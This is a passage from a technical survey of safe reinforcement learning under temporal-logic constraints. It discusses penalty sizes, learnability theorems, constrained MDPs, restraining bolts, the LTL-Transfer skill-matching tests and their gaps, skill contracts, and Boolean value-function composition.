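If any safe policy exists, an optimal policy for the new rewards is safe and earns as much as any safe policy can. The proof considers policies that choose the action from the current state alone. If outcomes are deterministic, such a policy either fails within n steps or returns to an earlier state and repeats the same cycle forever without failing. A penalty incurred within n steps outweighs r_max/(1 − γ), the most the agent could ever earn.

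The penalty given by this formula can be very large. A five-by-five map with a four-state machine has 100 combined states, and with γ = 0.95 and a maximum reward of 1, the penalty is about 3,400. A new temporal-logic formula with an eight-state machine raises the penalty to about 570,000 on the same map. If outcomes involve chance, the designer must also divide by the lowest probability of any path of length n. With 100 states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, this can multiply the penalty by 10¹⁰⁰. These are worst-case figures, and most tasks need a far smaller penalty.

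Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, reach a similar conclusion for deterministic systems, including those with continuous states. They prove that some finite penalty always works and that any larger one does too, but note that the minimum often cannot be computed. In theory the designer can therefore choose a huge penalty, but they warn that an arbitrarily large one may lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble in practice. They also cite a benchmark in which penalty methods found constraint-satisfying controllers and outperformed algorithms designed for constraints. However, success on one task does not establish that the same penalty is large enough for the next.

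*The Weakest Link* (2026), on training language models to reason, considers a penalty that grows without limit. If the optimal policy's value stays finite in the limit, the policy must satisfy the constraint almost surely, because any positive chance of a breach would make its value minus infinity. The value can stay finite only if at least one policy obeys the constraint. If the agent has to set out for the axe and every route breaches the constraint by crossing ice beside the wood, every policy has a value of minus infinity and the penalty gives no basis for choosing between them.

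### How much experience is enough

If the agent directly maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, without discounting, the optimal policy is correct by definition, and the remaining difficulty is finding it.

Theorists often ask whether a learning algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC). Here, that means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the same polynomial limit must hold for every environment. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense exactly when a fixed number of initial steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies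 it.

Their proof uses two environments that an agent cannot tell apart without luck. In terms of the axe and the wood, the agent stands in fog with two paths in front of it. One leads to the axe and the other to the wood, and each attempt at either path gets through with probability p. Otherwise the agent is back where it started. In the second environment the paths are swapped. Until an attempt gets through, the agent has no information about which path is which and can do no better than guess. The chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, so an algorithm that works in both environments needs at least

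N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 0.1, that is 161 samples for p = 0.01 and about 16,000 for p = 0.0001. The limit on samples may not depend on p, which the agent does not know, so no finite number is enough for every environment.

"Never wood before axe" is unlearnable in both its weak and strong forms. However long the agent has gone without touching either object, it could next touch the wood and break the rule, or touch the axe and satisfy it permanently. The weak form, ¬wood W axe, is a safety property, but no finite run without the axe can confirm it. The strong form, ¬wood U axe, is co-safe, but no finite run without the wood can refute it. Yang and colleagues show that every formula outside the learnable class has an infinite run like this, where at any point a different continuation could reverse the verdict. They use that run to construct a pair of environments in which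 the formula is hard to learn.

They also tested existing algorithms on the simplest version of the problem, reaching a goal state, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

The theorem is about the worst case, which some restrictions avoid. A rule with a deadline, such as "no wood before the axe in the first 100 steps", is learnable because 100 steps are enough to tell whether a run obeyed it. Most experiments limit the length of an episode, so the theorem does not rule out guarantees for them. Knowing a lower bound on the transition probabilities also helps, because it excludes environments with an arbitrarily small p. Even then, a PAC guarantee allows a shortfall of ε, so with ε = 0.01 the learned policy may fail in one more run out of a hundred than the best policy does.

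At about the same time, Alur and colleagues proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety rules, even if the number of samples need not be polynomial. For example, suppose an agent can wait forever in either of two places. The first is safe, but in the second the agent breaks the rule with probability δ at each step. Waiting forever in the second place therefore breaks the rule with probability 1, however small δ is. But if δ is small enough, the agent will probably see no violation during training and so cannot tell the two places apart.

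The same sensitivity affects an agent that plans with a slightly wrong model. Alur and colleagues give an environment in which some policy obeys a safety rule with probability 1. An arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can make a different policy look optimal, but that policy obeys the rule with probability 0 in the true environment. Discounted reward does not have this sensitivity, because rewards in the distant future add little to the total.

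### What a discounted reward makes learnable

The same property of discounting leads to a positive result. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that an objective that gives each infinite run a score is PAC-learnable if it is uniformly continuous. This means that for every ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. The paper also proves that an objective is learnable with a bounded amount of computation if a program can calculate its score to any desired accuracy. Neither result requires the number of samples to be polynomial.

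The discounted reward machine passes both tests. In the axe example, it gives a reward of at most 1, and only once. With γ = 0.95, a reward received at step 90 or later adds less than 0.01 to the score, so two runs that agree up to that point have nearly equal scores. The formula ¬wood U axe fails the continuity test. Two runs can agree for a million steps, touching neither object, and then one touches the axe and scores 1 while the other touches the wood and scores 0.

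The positive result therefore applies to the discounted reward, which may favour a different policy than the formula does. In the two-route example, an algorithm with this guarantee will reliably learn to take the short path, and so will break the rule in one run out of ten.

### Budgets for violations

The most common constraint in safe reinforcement learning is a limit on expected cost, which turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP). The designer sets a budget for violations instead of guessing a penalty, but the budget still permits individual violations. Suppose the budget on the map with the 20-step detour allows an average of one violation per hundred runs. The best policy takes the short path with probability 0.1 and the detour otherwise. Its value is about 0.389, compared with 0.358 for always taking the detour. It uses the entire budget because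 a policy with fewer violations would have a lower value.

PPO-LTL, the method by Zhang and colleagues that penalises violations of a formula, builds this scheme into proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. The costs of violations enter training with a multiplier λ, which acts as an adjustable penalty. After each update, λ changes by an amount proportional to

measured cost − budget,

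but never falls below zero. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds its budget and falls when the agent stays within it, so the designer does not have to find a number such as 4.1 by hand. The agent still has to train on the new task for λ to adjust.

The convergence theorem for PPO-LTL is weaker than a safety guarantee. It shows that training approaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer improve the combined objective, but the policy there need not be the best one. The bound for the multiplier also contains a term as large as the biggest possible gap between cost and budget, and this term does not shrink with more training. The bounded quantity can never exceed that gap anyway, so the theorem gives little assurance that the final policy stays within budget.

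The experimental results are mixed. In the driving simulator CARLA, the stricter version of PPO-LTL had a collision rate of 0.143, compared with 0.262 for plain PPO, each averaged over three training runs with a spread of about 0.11. A variant trained without the collision rule had a rate of 0.159, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that rule. In the second environment, a robot moves among coloured zones under rules such as "avoid blue until green". Plain PPO hit walls least often there, at 3.7 per cent, compared with 4.3 and 4.7 per cent for the two versions of PPO-LTL. The results table for that environment lists wall hits but not breaches of the ordering rules.

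### Restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) studies a learning agent constrained by a separate module with its own sensors and formulas. The module, named after a Star Wars device that limits what a droid can do, gives the agent extra reward for satisfying a formula. It also reports the state of the formula's automaton, but not the propositions that determine that state. The paper proves that the agent can learn an optimal policy with standard algorithms from its own observations and the automaton's state.

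In one experiment, a simulated robot at a cocktail party had to serve everyone one drink and one snack without giving alcohol to minors. The robot could not perceive anyone's age, but the bolt could. After about a minute of simulation, the robot learned a policy that met the specification.

This kind of bolt rewards the agent for following the rules but does not force it to. De Giacomo and colleagues write that the agent conforms to the rules "as much as possible", and they do not guarantee that it obeys them even after training. The extra reward competes with the agent's other rewards, as the penalty did in the two-route example, so its size matters. A designer can also write a formula that the agent cannot satisfy. Verifying the finished policy would require a model of how the agent's actions affect the propositions in the formula, which the method does not otherwise need.

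The bolt itself is reusable. In the video game Breakout, the same bolt required two agents to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. One agent could only move its paddle, while the other could also shoot. Both learned to follow the rule, but each had to train with the bolt.

### Requiring probability one

A stricter approach maximizes reward only among policies that satisfy the formula with probability 1. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for ω-regular properties, which include everything LTL can express.

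If a rule only forbids certain states, a best policy exists whenever some policy obeys the rule with probability 1. In the product, ¬wood W axe is such a rule. The strong form, which also requires the agent to reach the axe, may have no best policy. For example, if the agent earns 1 for every step by a fire and must eventually fetch the axe, leaving one step later always earns more, but never leaving breaks the rule.

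Zeitler and colleagues prove that an agent can nevertheless get arbitrarily close to the highest reward. The agent restricts itself to states from which it can still satisfy the rule with probability 1. It pursues reward within those states for a fixed number of steps, then switches to a policy that satisfies the rule. An algorithm can find a near-optimal policy in polynomial time if it has a complete description of the environment.

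For environments without such a description, they return to ordinary reinforcement learning with a large penalty, which in their experiments is −r_max/((1 − γ)γᵀ), where T is the maximum episode length. With γ = 0.95 and T = 100, the penalty is again about 3,400. The formula doesn't include transition probabilities, so the penalty can be too small when breaches are rare. If the short path in the earlier example caused a breach in one run out of 10,000 and the detour ended at step 60, the penalty would have to exceed 9,400.

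The method was tested on three simulated tasks in which aircraft follow a leader. The table shows the share of episodes in which each algorithm's best policy satisfied the whole constraint. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is another standard algorithm, and constrained policy optimization (CPO) is designed for limits on expected cost.

| Algorithm | One aircraft | One aircraft with obstacles | Two aircraft |
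|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, penalty for safety only | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| PPO, penalty for the whole constraint | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SAC, penalty for the whole constraint | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| CPO | 100% | 0% | 12% |

In the task with two aircraft, both had to keep visiting a target region while staying apart. CPO sent both into the region, which sometimes succeeded and otherwise broke the safety rule. SAC never sent them there. SAC trained on the same penalised reward as PPO, so a reward with the right optimum did not ensure that training found it. CPO had about a quarter as much training experience as the others, which makes its results harder to compare. PPO's perfect score is strong evidence that the approach can work on these tasks, but it is an observed frequency and does not prove that the probability is 1.

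GenZ-LTL, a method for following formulas outside the training set, also treats conditions to avoid as hard constraints instead of trading them against reward.

### A new formula makes a new product

All these optimality and convergence results apply to a particular product of environment and automaton. A new formula has a different automaton and therefore a different product, even if the map stays the same. Suppose an agent has learned an optimal policy for ¬wood U axe, and the next task adds that it may not touch the axe before it has fetched water. The new automaton must record whether the agent has the water, but the old policy does not take that as input. Although optimal for the old task, the policy may perform poorly in the new one or even violate its constraints.

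If the agent runs the same policy from the same starting states in the same environment, its runs have the same probabilities whatever formula the designer uses to judge them. A policy that never entered lava before will still never enter it. But the new task usually requires the agent to behave differently, for example by switching to another skill halfway or responding to a new automaton state, and then the old probabilities no longer apply.

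Training on many formulas enlarges the product, because its states now include the formula the agent has to follow. A guarantee for this larger problem can cover every formula in the training set, but extending it to other formulas requires a further argument about how the policy generalises.

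## Checking learned skills against a new task before running them

Before the agent moves, LTL-Transfer compares the conditions attached to each learned policy with the conditions in the new task's automaton and runs only policies that fit, so it does not rely on a policy to generalise to a new formula. Liu and colleagues write that this preserves safety constraints in zero-shot reuse, and that two earlier methods for unseen formulas cannot guarantee this. On a deterministic map, their safety claim holds if every skill ends the way its label indicates, but the published algorithm does not check that condition.

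### How the agent learns the original policies

The policies come from LPOPL (LTL Progression for Off-Policy Learning), which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in their paper on teaching one agent several tasks. LPOPL progresses each training formula in every possible way and treats each distinct remainder as a subtask with its own action values. From F(axe ∧ F wood) and F(grass ∧ F wood), it gets three subtasks: the two formulas themselves and F wood, which is what remains of the first formula after the agent reaches the axe and of the second after it reaches the grass. As in QRM, every step updates the action values of all subtasks, so practice on one task also improves the others. Rewards work as in the axe-and-wood reward machine.

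Liu and colleagues use a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units for each subtask. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that Q-learning, the underlying algorithm, is generally no longer guaranteed to reach an optimal policy when a network replaces a table of values. A policy learned under a rule may therefore still break that rule when the agent starts from some cells, even on a simple map.

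On its own, LPOPL can run a new task only if the task's formula is what remains of a training formula after part of it has been satisfied. For example, an agent trained on F(axe ∧ F wood) already has a policy for F wood. LPOPL does not attempt other new tasks because it has no policy for them.

### Cutting policies into skills

Each LPOPL policy belongs to one state of a training task's automaton. The automaton stays in that state as long as the propositions satisfy the condition on the state's loop, the edge that leads back to the same state. Otherwise it leaves by another edge. LTL-Transfer makes a separate skill for each of these exits. A skill consists of:

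- the policy
- e₁, the condition on the loop, which should hold while the skill runs
- e₂, the condition on the exit, which should end the skill
- f, a function that gives, for each environment state s, the estimated probability that the policy leaves by this exit if it starts in s

To estimate f, the program runs the policy N times from each state s and counts the number of runs, n, that leave by the given exit. It then sets f(s) to n/N.

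Several skills can share one policy. At the start of F axe ∧ F wood, the loop is ¬axe ∧ ¬wood, and the agent can leave it by touching the axe first, the wood first or both at once. Suppose the learned policy heads for the wood from cells near the wood and for the axe from cells near the axe. The "axe first" and "wood first" skills then move the agent the same way in every cell, but the "axe first" skill has f = 1 near the axe and f = 0 near the wood, while the "wood first" skill has the opposite values.

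The rollouts do not depend on the new task, so they have to be run only once per environment. Because f covers every state, it also provides an estimate for a chained skill that starts in an unfamiliar place. The drawback is the amount of computation required. The test maps have 361 cells (19 × 19), and Liu and colleagues spread the rollouts over many processors of a university cluster.

### Two tests for a match

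Suppose that the new task's automaton is in some state. Write *stay* for the condition on its loop, *go* for the condition on the edge that the agent should take next, and *fail* for the condition on the edge into the failure state, if there is one. At the start of F wood ∧ (¬wood U axe), and with the axe as the next goal, these are:

- stay = ¬wood ∧ ¬axe
- go = axe ∧ ¬wood
- fail = wood ∧ ¬axe

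Let sat(g) mean that some combination of true and false propositions satisfies g. Liu and colleagues propose two tests. A skill passes the "constrained" test if

¬sat(e₁ ∧ ¬stay) ∧ ¬sat(e₂ ∧ ¬go).

In words, everything that the skill's loop allows must keep the new automaton where it is, and everything that ends the skill must trigger the desired edge. The "relaxed" test is

sat(e₁ ∧ stay) ∧ sat(e₂ ∧ go) ∧ ¬sat(e₁ ∧ fail) ∧ ¬sat(e₂ ∧ fail) ∧ ¬sat(e₂ ∧ stay).

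Here the skill's conditions only have to overlap with the desired ones, but neither may overlap with the failure edge. The last clause ensures that the new automaton moves when the skill ends by e₂.

The table shows the results of both tests for two skills. The agent learned the plain skill from the formula F axe and the careful skill from ¬wood U axe.

| Requirement | Plain skill: e₁ = ¬axe, e₂ = axe | Careful skill: e₁ = ¬wood ∧ ¬axe, e₂ = axe |
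|---|---|---|
| Relaxed: e₁ overlaps stay | yes | yes |
| Relaxed: e₂ overlaps go | yes | yes |
| Relaxed: e₁ excludes fail | no, it allows wood without axe | yes |
| Relaxed: e₂ excludes fail | yes | yes |
| Relaxed: e₂ excludes stay | yes | yes |
| Constrained: e₁ implies stay | no, it allows wood without axe | yes |
| Constrained: e₂ implies go | no, it allows axe and wood together | no, it allows axe and wood together |

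The plain skill fails both tests because ¬axe places no condition on wood. The careful skill passes the relaxed test but fails the constrained one. Since the edges out of an automaton state never overlap, any skill that passes the constrained test also passes the relaxed test.

In this grid world a cell holds at most one object, so the agent can never touch axe and wood together. The constrained test uses only the formulas, not the map, so it rejects the careful skill because of this impossible event. It also rejects the plain axe skill for the soft order F(axe ∧ F wood), where *go* is again axe ∧ ¬wood. The relaxed test accepts the plain skill for this order because a soft order has no failure state.

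Reversing the comparison can let an unsafe skill pass. The first preprint of *Skill Transfer for Temporally-Extended Task Specifications* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) describes the constrained test correctly in the main text, but the formula in its appendix is reversed, requiring that whatever satisfies the new task's conditions also satisfy the skill's conditions. The plain axe skill passes that version, since ¬wood ∧ ¬axe implies ¬axe and axe ∧ ¬wood implies axe. The agent could then walk through the wood. Later versions print the correct formula.

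### From a match to a run

Given a new formula, LTL-Transfer proceeds as follows:

1. Build the formula's automaton.
2. Delete every edge for which no skill passes the matching test.
3. Find all remaining paths from the current state to "accepted". If there are none, stop and report failure.
4. Collect the skills that match the first edge of any of these paths, and run the one with the highest f in the agent's current position.
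5. If the automaton has changed state, go back to step 3. Otherwise discard that skill and run the next best one. If no skills are left, stop and report failure.

With the plain axe and wood skills, step 2 deletes every edge that leads from the start of the axe-and-wood task towards "accepted", so the agent never starts. With the careful skill and the relaxed test, a path remains, and the agent runs the careful skill to reach the axe. The loop's condition is then ¬wood and the next edge's condition is wood. The plain wood skill matches these exactly, so the agent runs it to finish the task.

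Choosing the highest f at each step is greedy, so the chosen skill may reliably complete the next edge but leave the agent in a cell from which none of the remaining skills works. Liu and colleagues name longer-term planning as future work.

### Results in simulation

Liu and colleagues tested the method on four maps with nine types of object. They trained the agent on 50 formulas and tested it on five sets of 100 formulas that were not in the training set. Each set used one of the three kinds of order, a mixture of them or no order at all. The hard set contains demanding tasks such as

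F wood ∧ F axe ∧ (¬wood U grass) ∧ (¬grass U workbench) ∧ (¬workbench U bridge),

which requires the bridge, workbench, grass and wood in strict sequence, with the axe at any time.

The table gives the results with the relaxed test after training on 50 mixed formulas.

| Test set | Tasks solved | Can a run break the formula for good? |
|---|---|---|
| No order | 100% | no |
| Soft | 100% | no |
| Strictly soft | 100% | no |
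| Mixed | over 95% | yes, where a formula contains a hard order |
| Hard | lowest of the five | yes |

Liu and colleagues report success on over 90 per cent of 100 formulas for the harder tasks. With the constrained test, the agent solved significantly fewer tasks of every type, and the types were about equally difficult.

LTL-Transfer never violated a formula. Violations were impossible in three of the five sets because their formulas have no failure state, so only the hard and mixed sets, which contain 200 formulas, provide evidence about safety.

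LTL2Action (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains one policy that receives an encoding of the formula. When trained on the same 50 formulas, it violated about as many formulas on those sets as an agent that moved at random, although it did nearly perfectly on the sets without failure states. Fifty formulas may be too few for a network to learn what the operators mean, and Liu and colleagues write that their own method needs orders of magnitude fewer training tasks. In a later comparison, *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), LTL2Action had violation rates between 0 and 14 per cent on three test formulas. The near-random rate thus shows how LTL2Action behaves with very little training data and does not represent the method in general.

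Without the transfer step, LPOPL solved fewer tasks than an agent that moved at random, because LPOPL did not attempt formulas outside its set of remainders. The random agent had 500 steps per task, far more than most tasks need.

### Results on a robot

Liu and colleagues also ran the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in a room divided into 31 grid cells. The robot could fetch a book from a shelf or a bottle of juice from a kitchen counter, and take either to one of two desks or to a couch. The agent learned skills from 20 training tasks and then transferred them to 100 new ones. The robot carried out 50 of the new tasks and succeeded at all of them. At least 17 of those 50 contained a hard order, such as not going to a desk before the bookshelf.

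The robot had learned only to navigate between cells. Separate software planned its movements and grasped the objects, and the robot picked them up and put them down automatically when it reached the right place. The trial therefore shows that a real robot can carry out a plan made of learned grid skills. It provides little evidence about rules that the robot could break between two cells, for instance by brushing against something while turning. If the 17 runs are treated as independent samples, the absence of breaches is also compatible with a true breach rate of up to 16 per cent.

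### The exits that neither test covers

Both matching tests examine e₁ and e₂. A policy can also leave its training state by a different edge, which neither test covers.

Suppose the agent has a policy for F axe ∧ F wood and starts one cell from the wood. The new task is F wood ∧ (¬wood U axe). The "axe first" skill has e₁ = ¬axe ∧ ¬wood and e₂ = axe ∧ ¬wood, which are exactly *stay* and *go*, so it passes even the constrained test. But from this cell, the policy takes the agent to the wood first. The rollouts recorded this, and f is 0 here. However, the published algorithm runs the matching skill with the highest f and sets no minimum. If no better skill is available, the agent runs this one and breaks the rule, even though the map is deterministic. The same can happen later in a run, after the better skills have failed.

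The example is plausible. Liu and colleagues report that agents trained only on soft orders transferred to the other types almost as well as agents trained on mixed formulas. If a skill from a soft-order task passes the relaxed test for a hard order, its loop must exclude the forbidden object. Because a soft order has no failure state, touching that object counted as progress in training. The policy may well seek out the object, and only f shows from which cells it does so.

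Liu and colleagues observed no violations, so either such cases did not arise or their program screens them out in a way the published algorithm does not describe.

#### What soundness means here

The papers state that the algorithm is "sound" and that both matching tests prevent failure through an unsafe transition, but they give no proof. According to the preprints, soundness means that if the algorithm reports success, the run satisfies the formula. Any program that tracks the automaton and reports success only when it reaches "accepted" is sound in this sense, even if it moves the agent at random. Soundness therefore does not rule out violations, since a program can let the agent touch the wood too early, end in the failure state, report failure, and still be sound.

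A minimum value for f would supply most of the missing argument. Suppose that a skill has passed the relaxed test. A step that breaks the rule satisfies *fail*, so it satisfies neither e₁ nor e₂. A rollout with such a step leaves the loop by the wrong exit and lowers f. If the rollouts describe the environment correctly, it follows that

probability of a breach while the skill runs ≤ 1 − f(s),

where s is the state in which the skill starts. If neither the moves nor the policy involve chance, f is always 0 or 1, and a single rollout from each cell is enough to determine it. An agent that ran only skills with f = 1 could not break the rule.

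The argument also holds only if the program stops a skill as soon as the new automaton changes state, because the next state may have a different failure edge. Liu and colleagues specify this stopping rule in a revised preprint.

#### When the agent can slip

On a slippery map, even the careful skill can end on the wood. It then exits by the edge wood ∧ ¬axe, which is a failure in the new task, as it was in training. LTL-Transfer does not intervene while a skill is running, so it detects the violation only afterwards.

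The bound still applies, but the risks of successive skills add up. If f is at least 0.99 at the start of each of four skills, the chance of a breach over the whole task is at most about 4 per cent. However, f is an estimate, and confirming that it is at least 0.99 for a single cell with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 rollouts without a failure. Doing this for 361 cells takes more than 100,000 rollouts per policy.

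The skill with the highest f is also not always the least risky. Suppose that one skill reaches the axe in 90 per cent of rollouts and breaks the rule by touching the wood in the other 10 per cent, while another reaches the axe in 85 per cent and ends harmlessly at a shelter in the rest. The algorithm picks the first skill because its f is higher.

Training makes this worse, because discounting can favour a risky short path. Liu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9. At that value, and with no separate penalty for a breach, an optimal policy takes a detour of two extra moves only if the detour avoids a risk of more than 19 per cent. Even a skill learned under the rule "no wood before axe" may therefore take the agent close to the wood.

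Liu and colleagues tested slippery maps, with slip probabilities from 0 to 0.4, and found that transfer success fell by only about 3 per cent. They conclude that the method solved tasks on deterministic and stochastic maps without violating any safety constraint, but for the slippery maps they report only success rates. The first preprint reports no violations "in all of our runs", but those runs used only deterministic maps.

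The small drop limits how often the rule can have been broken, because every violation is also an unsuccessful run. Refusals before the start depend on the formulas, not the terrain, so slipping should not affect them. Violations could therefore be among the extra 3 per cent of failures and among runs that would otherwise have stopped halfway. The method worked well despite slips in these tests, but the success rates do not show that no violations occurred.

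### What has to stay the same

The environment must not change between the rollouts and the new task. If someone moves the wood, every e₁ and e₂ stays the same and the skills still pass the matching tests. But f still describes the old map, so a route that used to avoid the wood may now go through it. The method therefore transfers skills to new formulas only within the same environment.

The labels must also be correct. If the labelling function misses a patch of wood, the rollouts miss it too, and even a perfect value of f offers no protection.

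The program must also be able to list the environment's states and start the policy in each of them. This is easy in a simulator with 361 cells. If the state also recorded whether each of ten doors was open, there would be 361 × 2¹⁰, or about 370,000, states. For continuous environments, Liu and colleagues suggest estimating f from samples. The program would then rely on estimates for states it never tried, and the argument for f = 1 would no longer give certainty.

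LTL-Transfer accepts only co-safe formulas, which excludes a permanent ban such as G ¬lava. The designer can write ¬lava U wood instead, but then the ban ends when the agent reaches wood.

### Safety by refusal

Some of the safety comes from the agent declining tasks. In an early trial with Spot, the agent had learned two tasks, fetching the book before going to desk A and fetching the juice before going to desk B. The robot then completed eight new delivery tasks with soft orders but refused two with strict sequences, including book, desk A, juice, desk B.

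The refusal follows from the relaxed test. While the robot fetches the book, its skill rules out desk A, but its loop condition e₁ allows the juice and desk B. The new task forbids both at that stage, so e₁ overlaps with *fail*. The route to the book may have passed neither the juice nor desk B. The test ignores the route, so it can reject a skill that would have been safe on this map, because e₁ allows events that the policy never causes. The test is also too lenient about exits that lie outside e₁ and e₂.

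With the constrained test, the agent often refuses tasks even when they have no safety constraint to violate. In one example, an agent that had learned from five formulas had to visit the workbench, the grass and the axe in any order. No skill matched exactly, so the agent did not start. With the relaxed test, it visited all three and crossed some wood on the way, which the formula permitted.

Liu and colleagues found that runs on the mixed formulas failed under the constrained test mainly because no path to "accepted" remained. Under the relaxed test, the agent had usually tried all its matching skills without getting any further. It may then stop partway through a task, for example with the book in its gripper. It has broken no rule at that point, but in a real building, a robot that halts in a doorway may cause problems that the formula does not cover.

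On the mixed set, the agent's zero violation rate must come mostly from choosing suitable skills rather than from refusing tasks. It completed over 95 per cent of the tasks and declined or abandoned the rest, while LTL2Action broke formulas about as often as random movement. Refusal plays a larger part with fewer training formulas or in the constrained test. A violation rate that counted only the tasks the agent started would separate the two effects.

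Training on more formulas reduces refusals, but covering every possible condition is hard. Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Skill Machines* that with n propositions, there are 2^(2ⁿ) conditions that a task might require the agent to reach, and as many that it might have to maintain on the way. For three propositions, that is 256 of each. In a grid where each cell holds at most one of nine objects, only ten labels can occur, but that still leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 distinguishable conditions.

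Nangue Tasse and colleagues credit LTL-Transfer with a way to determine when skills do not transfer, and they give an example of what remains unsolved. A robot has learned separate policies for reaching a button, a cylinder and a blue region. Its new task is to go to the button and then the cylinder without ever entering a blue region. All three policies cross blue regions in their path, so none is suitable, and the robot would have to learn new skills for reaching the button and the cylinder while avoiding blue regions.

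## Combining separately learned skills and proving properties of the whole

LTL-Transfer runs learned skills unchanged and does not attempt a task if none of them fits. Other methods build the missing behaviour, either by chaining skills so that each ends where the next can start, or by merging value functions into a skill that the agent never trained. Under a hard ordering constraint, the combined behaviour must still avoid the forbidden object until the agent is allowed to touch it.

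### Contracts between skills

Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, give each skill a contract, much as engineers specify the parts of a machine. It consists of:

- entry conditions, the set of states in which the skill may start
- exit conditions, the set of states in which it should end
- a time limit
- a probability p

A skill meets its contract if, from every entry state, it reaches an exit state within the time limit with probability at least p. For any two skills, either all or none of the first skill's exit states must be entry states of the second. Otherwise, whether the second skill can start would depend on where the first one stopped.

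A planner then uses a small model in which each action runs one skill, leading to the skill's exit with probability p and to a failure state with probability 1 − p. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) prove that the real chain of skills reaches its goal at least as often as the model predicts.

Take three skills that fetch water, an axe and wood in strict sequence, each with p = 0.98. The first ends in its exit set with probability at least 0.98. Wherever in that set it stopped, the second succeeds with probability at least 0.98, and the same goes for the third. The chain therefore succeeds with probability at least

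0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.941.

The skills need not succeed or fail independently. The second skill's contract covers every state in the first skill's exit set, so it holds even if the first skill always stops in the states that are hardest for the second.

This bound covers the ordering rule only if the exit conditions include it. Neary and colleagues note that a temporal-logic task becomes a task of reaching certain states in the product. So each exit state of the axe skill must pair an axe cell with an automaton state showing that no wood was collected too early. A run that breaks the rule cannot reach such a pair, so at most 5.9 per cent of runs break it. The true share may be lower, because runs that exceed a time limit also count as failures.

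A contract for F axe does not carry over to this task. The plain axe skill may reach the axe in 98 per cent of runs but cross the wood in all of them, so its p under the new rule is zero. The designer has to score the skill again under the new formula, and can use recorded runs to do so if they include the labels.

#### Starting outside the entry conditions

A skill's contract gives no lower bound when the skill starts outside its entry conditions. If the water skill ends on the wrong side of the pond in one of every ten successful runs, and the axe skill has no contract for starting there, the guarantee for the chain falls to 0.9 × 0.941 ≈ 0.85. If the water skill always ends there, the guarantee is zero, however well the axe skill performed in its own tests. The rule about exits and entries excludes such chains before the agent moves.

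The conditions for starting a skill can limit speed as well as position. In one of the experiments, the agent rolls a ball through a labyrinth. Under the contract, a skill may start only if the ball is within half a metre of the entry point and moving at no more than half a metre per second.

#### Measured contracts

The theorem requires p to hold from the worst entry state. Neary and colleagues estimate p by running each skill 300 times from randomly chosen entry states, which gives an average over those states. If a skill always succeeds from nine of its ten entry states and succeeds 80 per cent of the time from the tenth, the average is 98 per cent. Three such skills run in sequence could succeed in as few as 51 per cent of runs if each starts from its worst entry state. Sampling error can also make the estimate too high. With 294 successes in 300 runs, the true average could be as low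 as about 96 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, and three skills with that success rate would all succeed in about 88 per cent of runs. Neary and colleagues call the estimates rough but found them good enough for planning.

The main test is a grid labyrinth with lava in some rooms, where each action has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong and the agent must reach the goal with probability 0.95. The planner first chose four skills that led straight down past the lava. One of them needed a success rate of 0.97 but reached only 0.88 after all the training it was allowed. The planner then switched to five skills that avoid the lava rooms, each with a required success rate of about 0.99, since 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. The predicted success rates closely matched the measured ones.

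Neary and colleagues tested reuse by arranging the same six rooms into four labyrinths for the rolling ball. By the fourth, the agent had already learned every skill it needed, and the model predicted a success rate of at least 0.95 before the agent had taken a step there. This gives the reused skills a calculated safety bound, but errors in the estimates carry over to it. The rule against touching lava was the same in every labyrinth, whereas a new ordering rule would have changed which runs count as successes.

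### Merging value functions

Chaining skills cannot produce a route that none of them takes. In 2020 Geraud Nangue Tasse, Steven James and Benjamin Rosman proposed a Boolean task algebra, which computes a new skill from the value functions of old ones.

An ordinary value function is not enough for this, because it reflects only the best goal for its own task. The nearest blue object and the nearest square may lie in opposite directions, and neither value reveals where to find a blue square. The algebra uses an extended value function, Q(s, g, a), which gives the value of action a in state s if the agent means to end at goal g. During training the agent gets the lowest possible reward for ending anywhere else. The rules for combining two tasks are:

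- "A and B": min(Q_A, Q_B)
- "A or B": max(Q_A, Q_B)
- "not A": Q_max + Q_min − Q_A

Q_max is the value function for a task that rewards every goal, and Q_min is the one for a task that rewards none. The agent applies the rule to each goal separately and then heads for the goal with the highest result.

The table gives an example of the value of the best first move towards each object, with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

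| Object | Steps away | Blue | Square | Blue and square | Blue and not square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue circle | 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| beige square | 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| blue square | 5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 |

The agent goes to the blue square for "blue and square" and to the blue circle for "blue and not square", without having trained on either task.

The result is exact if the value functions are optimal and the tasks have the same states, actions, transitions, discount factor and rewards, except for the rewards at goals. The original proofs also assume that every action has only one possible outcome in a given state, though later work relaxed this.

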